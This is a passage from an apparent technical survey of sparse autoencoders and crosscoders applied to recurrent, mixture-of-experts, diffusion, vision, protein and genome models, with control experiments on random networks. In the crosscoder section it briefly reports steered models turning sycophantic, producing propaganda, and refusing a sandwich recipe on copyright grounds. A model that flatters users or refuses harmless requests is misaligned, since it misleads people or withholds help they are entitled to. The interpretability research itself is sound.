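*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders* (Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues, September 2026) makes a similar comparison and reports a much closer match, with 99.98% of Mamba-130M's features aligning strongly with a feature in Pythia-70M. The comparison used one layer from the middle of each model and 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. It measured alignment by Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens on which both features fire divided by the number on which at least one does.

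The 99.98% is the share of Mamba features whose best match had a similarity above 0.35. All the best matches scored between 0.234 and 0.412, and the team chose the cutoff after seeing this range. Two features that each fire on 1,000 tokens would share about 519 of them at a similarity of 0.35, and about 583 at 0.412, the highest in the study. The figure therefore means that nearly all the scores fall in the upper part of a narrow range, not that nearly all the features are the same.

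The paper does not include comparisons between seeds or estimate how similar unrelated features would be. The lack of any high scores is also odd, since features for single tokens should overlap almost completely. One possible explanation is that many features fire on a large share of all tokens. Two unrelated features that each fire on half of the tokens have a similarity of 1/3 by chance, not far below the cutoff. The paper gives no firing rates that would rule this out.

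Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge that their cutoffs only describe the observed data and that future work should measure chance levels. They also point out that the dictionaries differ in size, with 12,288 features for Mamba and 32,768 for Pythia. In their most interesting example, a Mamba feature fires on web addresses, hyphens and capitalised foreign words, while its closest match in Pythia fires only on line breaks after times in tables. They suggest Mamba's limited memory forces it to combine unrelated formatting, but its smaller dictionary could produce the same effect.

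### Replacing what a model writes to memory

SAEs on the residual stream don't directly describe a recurrent model's memory, and the memory is where these models differ most from transformers. Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, addressed this by decomposing the state itself, mainly in Qwen3.5-0.8B. At each token, a Gated DeltaNet layer updates its state $S$ by the rule

$$S_t = \alpha_t(I-\beta_t\mathbf{k}_t\mathbf{k}_t^\top)S_{t-1}+\beta_t\mathbf{k}_t\mathbf{v}_t^\top$$

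The term in brackets is the main addition to the simpler memory rule given earlier. It erases some of what the layer has already stored under the key $\mathbf{k}_t$. The last term, the write, is the outer product of the key and the value. For example, the key (1, 2) and the value (3, 1) give a matrix with rows (3, 1) and (6, 2).

WriteSAE is a TopK SAE trained to reconstruct the state, but each feature's direction is also a matrix made from two vectors. For a 128 × 128 state, such a matrix takes 256 numbers instead of 16,384. Because it has the same form as the model's own writes, it can take the place of one. The replacement test works as follows:

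1. Find a token where a learned matrix is active, and choose the strongest one.
2. Subtract the model's own write from the state.
3. Add the learned matrix, multiplied by its strength.
4. Continue running the model and measure how much its predictions change.

Young measured the change by KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predictions are identical. For comparison, the experiment also deleted the write without replacing it, and replaced it with a random matrix from the dictionary at the same strength. The median divergences were:

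| Model and layer | Learned matrix | Write deleted | Random matrix | Learned matrix beats deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 1 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 9 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 | 91.2% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 17 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 | 92.3% |
| Mamba-2-370M, layer 24 | 0.97 | 1.62 | 2.32 | 88.1% |

In one memory head of Qwen, the learned matrix did better than deletion at 92.4% of all 4,851 positions. The average across the 15 working heads of layer 9 was 89.3%. Mamba-2 writes to memory differently, so its dictionary used a form that matches those writes.

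However, beating deletion is a fairly weak test. At layers 1 and 17 of Qwen, the median divergence with the learned matrix was only 27% to 29% lower than with no write. The learned matrices contain some of the right information but are often poor substitutes for the real writes.

Matching the form of the writes also made little difference at layer 9 of Qwen. As a control, Young trained an ordinary SAE on the flattened state and reduced its strongest feature to the nearest matrix made from two vectors. This beat deletion 91.4% of the time, compared with 91.3% for WriteSAE. Young suggests that old entries fade so quickly at that layer that a single write dominates the state. In a separate comparison on Mamba-2, WriteSAE did better than the control, at 82.9% to 76.3%. On RWKV-7, both methods were close to chance.

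WriteSAE makes the features much smaller but doesn't necessarily reduce how many an SAE needs, because each learned matrix still represents one fixed key-value pair. An SAE might therefore still need a separate feature for every pair.

The same recipe failed on the larger Qwen3.5-4B. The SAE for this model had a lower reconstruction error than the one for the 0.8B model, but the learned matrices beat deletion only 48% of the time, about chance. Young suggests adding a loss term that rewards matching the model's writes.

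The learned matrices were also unstable. Fewer than 1% had a close match in a dictionary trained with another seed, although the number that resembled the model's writes and the number that didn't both stayed similar across seeds. SAEs on transformers also vary between seeds. Wang's team found a correlation of 0.81, but it isn't directly comparable because it measures when features fire rather than their directions.

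Young also derived a formula for how a small addition to the state changes the logit of a later token. It multiplies three quantities:

- how much of the addition survives the fading
- how well it matches the later token's query
- how well the retrieved vector matches the output direction for the predicted token

For eight learned matrices at one head, the formula explained a median of 98% of the variation in measured effects. In a broader test of 2,000 changes to the memory, it correctly predicted whether the logit would rise or fall in 84.6% of cases, but the predicted and measured sizes of the logit change had a correlation of only 0.16. The formula didn't work on Mamba-2 or the 4B model.

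Young could make the model produce particular words by using the formula to choose what to write. For words that the model initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th, writing the chosen direction at three positions, each at three times the usual strength, raised the share of continuations containing the target word from 33% to 100%. Across all types of target word, the share rose only from 8% to 25%. This shows that researchers can steer a recurrent model through its memory, but it isn't evidence for the learned matrices, because the direction came from the formula and the model's weights.

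An experiment on the 4B model did use learned features. Strengthening those most active at the ends of sentences reduced line breaks from 16.8 to 11.2 per 400 tokens, while strengthening random features did not. It isn't obvious why features for sentence boundaries should produce fewer line breaks, so this is better evidence that the features have an effect than that their descriptions are right. A similar attempt with features for proper nouns at another layer had no effect.

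### Ordinary SAEs on hybrid and mixture-of-experts models

Training on the residual stream seems much less troublesome. The *Qwen-Scope* collection covers seven models, including four Qwen3.5 hybrids. Two of the seven, Qwen3-30B-A3B and the hybrid Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, are mixtures of experts. *Qwen-Scope* uses the same training procedure for all seven models and reports few dead features. For the two mixture-of-experts models, it also trains dictionaries with an expansion factor of 64, instead of the usual 16, to find more specific features.

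This is good evidence that SAE training is practical on these architectures at a realistic size. But without reconstruction errors for each model, it is hard to tell whether the hybrids are more difficult to describe than the standard transformers. The two steering examples, which suppress unwanted Chinese text and produce a classical Chinese style, use Qwen3 models and so don't test the hybrids.

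### Tracing features to experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, researchers can also ask which expert produces each feature. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, trained SAEs with about a million features on the outputs of three expert layers in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Such an output is a weighted sum $\mathbf{y}=\sum_j g_j\mathbf{u}_j$, where $\mathbf{u}_j$ is the output of expert $j$ and $g_j$ is its weight from the router. Before the final selection of active features, the SAE's encoder is linear apart from a constant, so an active feature's strength splits exactly into contributions from the experts:

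$$f_i = \sum_j g_j\,(\mathbf{w}_{\text{enc},i}\cdot\mathbf{u}_j) + b_i$$

For example, suppose the router gives experts A and B weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the dot products of the feature's encoder row with their outputs are 1 and 9. The experts then contribute 0.6 and 3.6 to the feature's input, so B supplies 86% of it despite having the smaller weight. Counting how often the router chooses an expert can therefore be misleading about what the expert does.

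Zhuo and colleagues defined an expert as dominating a feature if its share of the contributions, averaged over a large body of text, was at least 20%. Between 85% and 93% of features had one or two dominant experts, even though eight experts are active on every token. Typical pairs of experts dominated hardly any of the same features.

The team then had GPT-5.5 interpret the features at layer 30. Of the sampled features that one expert dominated, 87% were for Java programming, compared with 2% in a sample from the other experts. Other experts specialised in front-end web code, geometry or punctuation. Of the 128 experts, 28 dealt mainly with computing, 20 with mathematics and reasoning, and 21 with the form of text, such as delimiters and document structure. Researchers might have missed this last category if they had sorted experts by subject.

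These results are encouraging because the SAE was trained only on the experts' combined output, yet most of its features line up with one or two experts. At layer 30, the largest contributor to a feature supplies 51% on average, while the largest router weight averages only 23%. Some of that difference is expected, because the largest of eight varying contributions would be high even if the experts did not specialise. Measuring the same thing for random directions would show how much of the difference this explains. The team suggests removing experts to see whether the features they dominate disappear, but did not run this test.

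*RouterInterp* (2026) describes simple classifiers that use SAE features of the residual stream to predict whether the router will activate a given expert. They did better than classifiers based on short sequences of tokens or on the same number of active neurons or principal components. So the features contain information relevant to routing, but the predictions don't show that the router uses those particular features.

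### Crosscoders that compare models

Researchers can train one crosscoder on two models, which avoids having to match features from separate SAEs. Each feature then has a decoder vector for each model rather than for each layer. If that vector is long for one model and very short for the other, the feature mainly belongs to the first model.

Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, trained two 5-layer models on a billion tokens of code, scientific papers and stories. One was a mixture of experts and the other was a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token. Both used the same number of parameters per token. A crosscoder on the third layer explained about 87% of the variance. It found 18,940 features shared by both models, 3,226 mainly in the dense model, and 910 mainly in the mixture of experts. They conclude that the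 mixture of experts learns fewer but more specialised features.

These counts are hard to interpret. There is no reason to expect separately trained models to use the same direction for the same concept, because rotating a model's residual stream and adjusting its weights to compensate would change every direction but leave its behaviour essentially the same. In a first attempt, many supposedly shared features had unrelated directions in the two models, and Chaudhari and colleagues took this to mean that the crosscoder had overestimated how much the models share. They then forced a set of shared features to have identical directions in both models. This makes sense for a model and a later version of itself, but much less for two models that started from different random weights. They also did not examine what the features represent, so the claim about specialisation rests mainly on counts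 and how often features fire.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared much larger models. They paired Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B, a mixture-of-experts model from OpenAI, with a version of Qwen3-8B trained by DeepSeek. The models split text into tokens differently, so the researchers first had to align activations that covered the same text. An ordinary crosscoder favours shared features because a feature that helps to reconstruct both models' activations reduces the loss more than one that helps with a single model. To counter this, the researchers reserved some features for each model and prevented those features from contributing to the other model.

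On artificial data with known concepts, this method recovered more of the concepts unique to one model, but usually also produced more false positives. Applied to Llama and Qwen, it found a Qwen feature for Chinese Communist Party narratives. Suppressing the feature made Qwen answer a question about Tiananmen Square more truthfully, and strengthening it made Qwen produce propaganda. A GPT-OSS feature controlled refusals over copyright. Strengthening it made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

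The researchers also tested the shared features by taking a direction that makes Llama sycophantic, finding the crosscoder features closest to it, and combining the corresponding Qwen directions. Adding the result to Qwen made it sycophantic too. They had found the Llama direction without the crosscoder, and no single feature was very similar to it, so this is fairly good evidence that the shared features align the two models meaningfully. However, Llama and Qwen3-8B are both standard transformers, so the test provides little evidence about more distant architectures.

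Jiralerspong and Bricken acknowledge that the method is unreliable. Most of the features reserved for one model did not reflect a meaningful difference in behaviour, which is unsurprising because the crosscoder has to fill the reserved places however similar the models are. Across five runs with different seeds or numbers of reserved features, the feature for Communist Party narratives appeared every time, one for American exceptionalism in Llama appeared in four, and narrower political features appeared in only two or three. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the method to find possible differences, which researchers should then check in other ways.

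### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model usually has the layers of a transformer but generates text differently. It starts with a row of blanks, predicts the missing tokens, keeps some predictions and predicts the rest again. Each position can attend to later positions as well as earlier ones.

To study which positions an SAE should learn from, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DLM-Scope*, trained separate SAEs on blank positions and on positions with visible text, at six layers each of Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B. As in other models, allowing more active features improved reconstruction, and deeper layers needed more of them. An automated procedure explained some features well, including one for mentions of the Internet of Things, and others poorly.

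The most surprising result was that inserting an SAE into an early layer sometimes improved the model's predictions. The team doesn't establish why this happens, and the effect was absent or much weaker in ordinary language models. The result also shows that loss is a flawed measure of faithfulness, because an SAE that improves the model's predictions isn't describing what the model normally does. Comparing the predictions directly, as in the WriteSAE experiment, would be more informative.

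Wang, Jiang and colleagues also found that steering often worked better in diffusion models than in comparable ordinary models, especially in deep layers. They scored each intervention by how much of the intended concept appeared and how fluent the text remained. At layer 27, the best score was 0.38 for Dream and −0.02 for Qwen-2.5-7B, but at layer 14 Qwen scored higher, 0.14 to 0.11. The difference may come mostly from how Dream generates text rather than from the quality of its features. The researchers could add a feature to every position at each of 30 steps, while Dream was still revising the text, whereas an ordinary model can't change a token it has already written.

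The features might also help explain why the order of filling in blanks matters. On 800 school maths questions, Dream answered 8% correctly when it filled in the blanks in random order, but 56% to 59% when it started with the ones it was most confident about. In the more successful orders, the features at blank positions changed more at first and then settled quickly. This correlation is suggestive at best, because it comes from only three orders.

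SAEs trained on the original Dream model worked almost as well on its instruction-tuned version as SAEs trained on that version, except at layer 27, the deepest one tested. This is the same pattern He and colleagues found in Llama.

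## Networks for images, proteins and other data

Many networks for other kinds of data are still transformers, trained on image patches or amino acids instead of words. If an SAE works on one of these, the method works on a different kind of data, but not necessarily on a different architecture. Convolutional networks are the clearest example of a different architecture. Some image generators and genome models combine convolutions with attention.

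| Network | Architecture | Data | One input to the SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | Convolutional | Photographs | A layer's neurons at one image position |
| Vision transformers | Transformer | Photographs cut into patches | The activation at one patch |
| SDXL Turbo | Convolutional, with transformer blocks | Images and captions | What one transformer block adds at one image position |
| ESM-2 | Transformer | Protein sequences | The activation at one amino acid |
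| Evo 2 | Mostly convolutional, with some attention | DNA | The activation at one DNA letter |

### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

Much of the early research on neurons and circuits used InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. Its best-understood neurons are probably its curve detectors, each of which fires on curves of a particular orientation, but some orientations have no neuron that responds to them. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) trained SAEs on five early layers and found features that closely match the known curve neurons, along with others that respond to several of the missing orientations.

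Gorton checked these features with artificial images of curves at many orientations and sizes. This is a cleaner test than using photographs, because the researcher knows exactly what each image contains. For other features, Gorton used feature visualisation, which generates an image that activates a feature strongly, and photographs that activated the feature at ten levels, from weak to strong.

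The SAE needed little change, but choosing its training data took some care. Most positions in a photograph, such as those on plain backgrounds, produce small activations. Gorton took ten positions from each image, favouring those with large activations. This saved compute but gave the SAE fewer chances to learn patterns that only ever produce small activations.

Most layers of InceptionV1 consist of parallel branches with filters of different sizes. Gorton at first trained SAEs on only one branch in each of two layers, expecting each feature to stay within a branch. But a later SAE trained on all of layer mixed3b showed that many features are spread over several branches. Even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight on the branch with 5×5 filters, where most of the curve detectors are. This resembles cross-layer superposition, except that the parts of a feature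 are all in the same layer, so one SAE can read them all. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) gives more examples of features concentrated in one branch, as well as examples of superposition across layers.

The new curve detectors, which fill gaps between the neurons' preferred orientations, may not each correspond to a separate concept in the network. Orientation varies continuously, and the SAE may only be dividing that range into intervals. A curve that falls between two neurons' preferred orientations may activate both weakly, and the SAE lowers its sparsity penalty by representing that combination with a single feature. Such features could be useful descriptions of these combinations without being units that later layers use.

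The same problem affects Gorton's most striking example, a neuron that fires on curves in two very different orientations. The SAE split it mainly into three features: one for each orientation and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was an error and trained more SAEs with a heavier L1 penalty. In these SAEs, that feature was weaker and the other two were stronger.

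The SAE's sparsity penalty would favour splitting a neuron that responds to both left and right curves into separate left and right features, even if the next layer uses that neuron as a single unit. Suppose a left curve activates this double neuron and a left-curve neuron, giving (1, 1, 0), and a right curve gives (1, 0, 1). A dictionary with one feature per neuron needs two features at strength 1 for either curve, for a penalty of 2$\lambda$. A feature that points along (1, 1, 0) needs a strength of only 1.41 for the left curve, so its penalty is 1.41$\lambda$, and the same holds for the right curve. Testing how the network uses the double neuron would require changing the features and measuring the effect on later layers.

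Gorton describes the paper as a very early report and gives examples rather than a systematic comparison. The examples are good evidence that SAEs can find readable features in a convolutional network, but whether those features are typical, and whether the network computes with them, is only weakly supported.

### Was superposition the wrong explanation?

Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argued that InceptionV1's neurons had never needed untangling. Cammarata helped make the original case for superposition while at OpenAI and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire. The essay reinterprets the best-known examples. According to the essay, the neuron that fires on cat faces and the fronts of cars detects a V shape common to both.

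Cammarata also revisits a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads this combination, although researchers had thought the network stored the car feature there for later neurons to recover. According to *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone's article on the essay, these neurons respond to symmetrical objects that face the camera. Feature visualisation made them look like dog neurons because the training photographs contain far more dogs than cars.

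Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1. Cammarata retrained the network with ordinary architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons are now easy to interpret, which is the essay's best-known figure. The explanation is that the old architecture made deep layers learn badly. The result suggests that SAEs may be less necessary for well-designed image networks, but it doesn't show that the original network's late neurons were interpretable. Cammarata's evidence about those neurons comes from retraining the original architecture and tracking how the least interpretable ones develop. Cammarata reports that they expand into related concepts rather than arbitrary ones.

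A more direct test of superposition is to give a network too few neurons. Leiphone describes an experiment in which Cammarata cut the layer mixed3b from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The ten neurons became broader, and one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten curve detectors. If superposition were the usual response to a shortage of neurons, the ten should have become mixtures of unrelated things.

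However, mixed3b is an early layer, and curves are probably too common in photographs for the theory to predict much superposition there. Squeezing a late layer would be a harder test. The essay comes closer to that test with versions of the improved network that differ in size by a factor of 300. Cammarata found all of them broadly readable. A single neuron in the smaller versions might respond to many kinds of car, while the larger versions have neurons for particular kinds. Neurons therefore seem to split as a network grows, much as SAE features split as a dictionary grows.

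Leiphone also reports that the SAE features responded several times more broadly than the original neurons. This conflicts with Gorton's examples, such as a neuron for boundaries with fur on one side, which the SAE split into a general boundary feature and a fur-specific one. Both could be right, since the breadth of SAE features depends on the dictionary's size and sparsity.

Other researchers were divided. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) quotes enthusiastic reactions but reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considered the essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture significantly. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thought it gave the public an unrealistic view of a field that understands less than 0.01% of what happens inside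 the best models.

Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis and accepts that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter, which is the main question for SAEs. Even if every neuron in a layer were readable, some of the network's concepts might exist only as combinations, which an SAE could find. Most of the combinations an SAE finds may also do no more than help it reconstruct activations. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) makes a related case for neurons in language models.

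The two approaches could be compared on newer convolutional networks such as ConvNeXt. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained an SAE on the last stage of a ConvNeXt that classifies aircraft. Leiphone gives ConvNeXt as an example of an architecture whose last-layer neurons are already over 99% readable. If so, SAE features should add little unless important concepts are spread over several neurons.

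### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. It has a residual stream, so researchers can use the same kind of SAE as for language models. The largest difference is in how they work out what a feature means. They can mark the patches where the feature is active and look for something those patches share, whereas with a language model they would read the surrounding words.

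In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues analysed about 6,600 SAE features from all layers. Early features respond to simple patterns and later ones to more meaningful content, as in convolutional networks. The researchers also found features specialised for curves. Since transformers lack the convolutional layers used in InceptionV1, curve detection probably results more from the images than from the architecture.

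They also found features for spatial position, which are easy to miss. Such a feature might fire on the top left of every image, whatever is there, so the patches that activate it most strongly would look unrelated if viewed outside their images. Kim and colleagues then replaced the network's computations with features in the residual stream to get simpler circuits, a vision counterpart to the replacement models used for language.

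Looking at patches gives only a guess about what a feature means. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tests such guesses with controlled experiments. If a feature seems to represent sand, for example, a researcher can suppress it on the sandy patches and check whether the network stops identifying sand there while its predictions for the rest of the image stay the same. Images suit such tests well because the researcher can change one area and use the others as a control.

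Thasarathan and colleagues, in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), trained a single dictionary for several vision models at once. Each model has its own encoder and decoder. At each training step, the method picks one model $i$, encodes its activation for an image, and uses the resulting features to reconstruct the activations of every model $j$ for the same image:

$$\mathbf{f} = \text{TopK}\big(W_e^i(\mathbf{x}^i-\mathbf{b}^i)\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}^j = W_d^j\,\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{b}^j$$

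Demou's team found that crosscoder features can get most of their information from only one or two inputs. A universal SAE makes it much harder for a feature to rely on a single source, because each model must be able to activate the shared features by itself.

The disadvantage is a strong bias towards concepts the models share. If only one model represents a concept, the other models' encoders can't detect it, and a feature for it helps little with most reconstructions. The shared features range from colours and textures to parts of objects, but counting them doesn't measure how similar the models are overall. The models, which include DINOv2 and SigLIP, are all transformers trained in different ways, so the result supports universality across training methods more than across architectures.

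### Image generators and denoising steps

Text-to-image diffusion models start from random noise and remove it in steps until a picture appears. The same network runs at every step, but its input changes from noise to a nearly finished picture. Researchers therefore have to choose which steps to train an SAE on and check whether a feature means the same thing at every step.

Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, in *One-Step is Enough* (2024), at first avoided the problem by using SDXL Turbo, which can make a picture in one step. SDXL Turbo is a convolutional network that contains transformer blocks, and the team trained SAEs on what several of those blocks add to the activations. Without further training, the SAEs also worked when SDXL Turbo used four steps, and even on the original SDXL, a separate model that uses many more. This is encouraging for transfer, although the two models are closely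 related because SDXL Turbo was made from SDXL.

Surkov and colleagues tested the features by turning them on and off during generation and looking at how the pictures changed. One block mostly affected composition, another local detail, and another colour and style. Some of these effects are easy to check in pictures, since adding a feature in one corner should change that corner. As with steering in language models, though, getting the expected change doesn't prove that a feature's direction is exactly right.

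The effect of changing a feature also depends on when it is changed. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) used TopK SAEs to study how concepts develop during generation. The locations of active features predicted the layout of the final picture surprisingly well before the first step was complete. Changing features early could alter the composition. Changing them midway mainly affected the style, and changing them near the end affected only small details of texture. So if changing a feature for "tree on the left" has no effect at a late step, the feature's description may still be right, because the tree's position is already fixed by then.

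SAEs have also worked on larger image generators. *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (2025) applied them to FLUX.1 and used an automated system to describe features from images. By this measure, SAE features of the residual stream were easier to interpret than MLP neurons. This result contrasts with Cammarata's essay, but it comes from a different network and scoring method.

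### Proteins and known biology

Protein language models treat each amino acid as a token. ESM-2, one of the most widely used, is a transformer trained to predict hidden amino acids from the rest of the sequence. Researchers can't tell what a feature has detected just by reading the amino acids, but they can compare where it fires with the binding sites, structural motifs and functional regions that biologists have labelled in many proteins.

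*InterPLM* (2024) made this comparison for SAEs trained on ESM-2:

| Units in one layer of ESM-2 | Units that match a known concept | Different concepts matched |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features | Up to 2,548 | Up to 143 |
| Neurons | Up to 46 | 15 |

The number of matching features overstates the SAE's advantage, because a dictionary has many more features than the layer has neurons. The 2,548 matches for 143 concepts would average about 18 features per concept, so many must be duplicates or narrow versions of one another. The number of different concepts is a fairer measure, and the SAE still finds more than nine times as many as the neurons do. Some of this advantage may come from having more candidates to search, but a gap this large is hard to explain that way alone.

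Incomplete labels can distort the scores in the other direction. Suppose a motif occurs in 100 proteins but the database marks it in only 60 of them. A feature that detects all 100 would seem to be wrong 40 times. Its precision would be 60% and its recall 100%, for an F1 score of 75 out of 100. *InterPLM* treated such apparent errors as possible missing annotations. It also found coherent features that matched no existing label and used a language model to suggest descriptions for them. These features may be the most interesting to biologists, but they have the least outside confirmation.

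### Genomes and single cells

Evo 2 is a genome model from the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation. It processes DNA one letter at a time and combines convolutions with some attention, so training an SAE on it means applying the method to a new architecture as well as new data. Goodfire worked with the institute to train one on layer 26 using BatchTopK, which keeps the strongest feature activations across a whole batch of positions.

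According to Goodfire, the collaboration found features for the boundaries between exons (the parts of a gene that cells keep) and introns (the parts they cut out), and for protein structures such as helices. The features for exons and introns in human DNA also worked on a stretch of the woolly mammoth genome. Another feature fires just after frameshift mutations. Cells read the protein-coding parts of genes three letters at a time, so inserting or deleting one letter usually garbles everything that follows. The feature responds less to mutations that do less damage. Comparing its responses to different mutations is a good example of testing a description by changing the input, much as Gorton did with artificial curves.

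The team often started from a known biological concept and searched for the features that best distinguished it. Mukherjee explains in a blog post that researchers usually do the reverse, taking a feature and asking what activates it. Starting from a concept makes sense for DNA, which people can't interpret by eye. But this kind of search can't show what share of the dictionary is meaningful, because it misses features that match no known concept.

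The Arc Institute's *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer* ranks features by how well they identify known parts of 100 bacterial genomes, and many have very high F1 scores. Because the ranking puts the best matches first, it doesn't show how typical they are of all the features.

*Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* compares SAE features with Evo 2's raw embeddings on a benchmark of labelled human DNA. The SAE features were more interpretable in 42 of 55 evaluations (76%), a clear advantage but a smaller one than in ESM-2. They did best in the middle layers.

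The post *Sparse Autoencoders for Single-Cell Models* argues that biology is an unusually good place to test interpretability methods, because the findings can be checked against decades of independent experiments. For models trained on gene activity in individual cells, researchers can compare a model's internal connections with databases of how genes affect each other. Models trained on board games have a similar advantage, since the true state of the board is known.

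Agreement with a biology database doesn't show how a model makes its predictions, though. The model might encode a binding site accurately but hardly use it, or predict a gene's activity from a correlation unrelated to how the gene is regulated.

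## Control experiments with random networks, repeated training and planted features

When an SAE finds readable features in a new network, the readability might come from the network, from the data passing through it, or from the SAE itself. To tell these apart, researchers run control experiments in which they train SAEs on networks with random weights, freeze parts of an SAE at random values, retrain an SAE with a different seed, or train one on artificial data with known features.

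### SAEs on networks with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. Their paper, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, was earlier titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The SAEs covered the residual stream at every layer of the smallest models, every second layer of Pythia-1B and every fourth layer of Pythia-6.9B.

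Some of the copies were the original models before training. For others, the team drew new weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. As a negative control, they ran the trained models with a fresh random vector for every token, so no word had a consistent representation.

A language model explained 100 random features from each SAE. Given passages with certain tokens marked, it then used each explanation to judge whether the feature fired on those tokens. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the negative control stayed near chance. The trained and random scores differed more in Pythia-70M. Reconstruction quality was also broadly similar for trained and random networks, and training the SAEs on a billion tokens instead of 100 million made little difference.

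Features in random networks tended to fire on only one or a few tokens, such as "papers" or "small", at every depth, but in trained networks, features in later layers fired on a wider variety of tokens. Some of these broad features still had accurate explanations, while the random networks had no features that were both broad and accurately explained.

Single-token features are trivial to describe, as Bricken's team found when they shuffled their model's weights. A random network can have them at every layer because each layer adds to the residual stream and usually leaves the token's own vector in place. Dictionary size might also help explain why random networks did better at larger model sizes. With an expansion factor of 64, the SAEs for Pythia-6.9B had 262,144 features, more than the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, while those for Pythia-70M had only 32,768.

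These results weaken any claim of transfer that rests only on automated scores. Features could score well at every layer of a 32-layer model, or in a recurrent or mixture-of-experts model, even if they only identified the current token. The Texas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku are stronger evidence because the word "Texas" doesn't appear in the prompt.

Heap and colleagues point out that even a random network passes on the sparse structure of its input, and an SAE may be describing this structure correctly. If an input is $\mathbf{x}=D\mathbf{z}$, where few entries of $\mathbf{z}$ are active, then multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives $(WD)\mathbf{z}$. This changes the directions but not $\mathbf{z}$, so the result is just as sparse. Their toy experiments suggest that random layers may also make some inputs sparser. They don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained networks.

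Other measures separate trained from random networks better. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with many seeds on GPT-2 and on a random copy. A large share of the features reappeared in nearly every run on the trained network, but a much smaller share did on the random one, even though automated scores could still be high. Dictionary size could also be part of the reason. If these dictionaries had 16,384 features, as in the main experiments, they were too small to have a feature for each of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens, and each run on the random network may have learned features for a different subset of tokens. A dictionary with at least one feature per token would be a fairer control.

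*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) compares SAE dictionaries for ten layers of SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, with dictionaries for the same layers of a copy with random weights. It measures leverage, which is roughly how much a dictionary relies on each direction to cover the activation space. Leverage was almost even across directions in the random network and less even in the trained one at all ten layers. So training the network changes what an SAE learns, though this is only one pair of models and doesn't show that the network uses the features.

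Random networks can also serve as a control when there is no SAE to train. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for meaningful features directly in a model's raw dimensions. None of 175 candidates passed its threshold in random versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, but 11 did in a random version of Mistral 7B.

### Freezing parts of the SAE

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the network unchanged and restricted the SAE's training instead. One version had decoder directions fixed at random values. Another let the directions move, but kept their cosine similarity with the random starting point at 0.8 or more. A third had a fixed random encoder, so training could change only the thresholds and the decoder.

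These are the results for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 160 active features:

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random start | 78.5% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 57.0% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 47.5% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Probing accuracy measures how well the best single feature detects a concept, such as a profession or a language, and guessing would score 0.5. Causal editing copies feature values from one word to another, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there. On automated interpretability, the SAE whose directions were kept near their starting values scored 0.88, and the fully trained SAE scored 0.90.

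The paper overstates its result in saying that the crippled SAEs match the trained ones. Its headline figures use the best crippled version for each measure, but no single version does well on all of them. Trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B. They also did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing, with only three seeds each.

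The causal editing scores at the other two layers are even less informative. The score is the average of two parts, one for changing the chosen fact and one for keeping other facts the same. An edit that does nothing gets 0 on the first and 1 on the second, so it scores 0.5. At layer 19 of Gemma, the trained SAE scored 0.51 and the crippled ones scored 0.49 to 0.51. One crippled SAE for Llama scored 0.485 even though it explained none of the variance.

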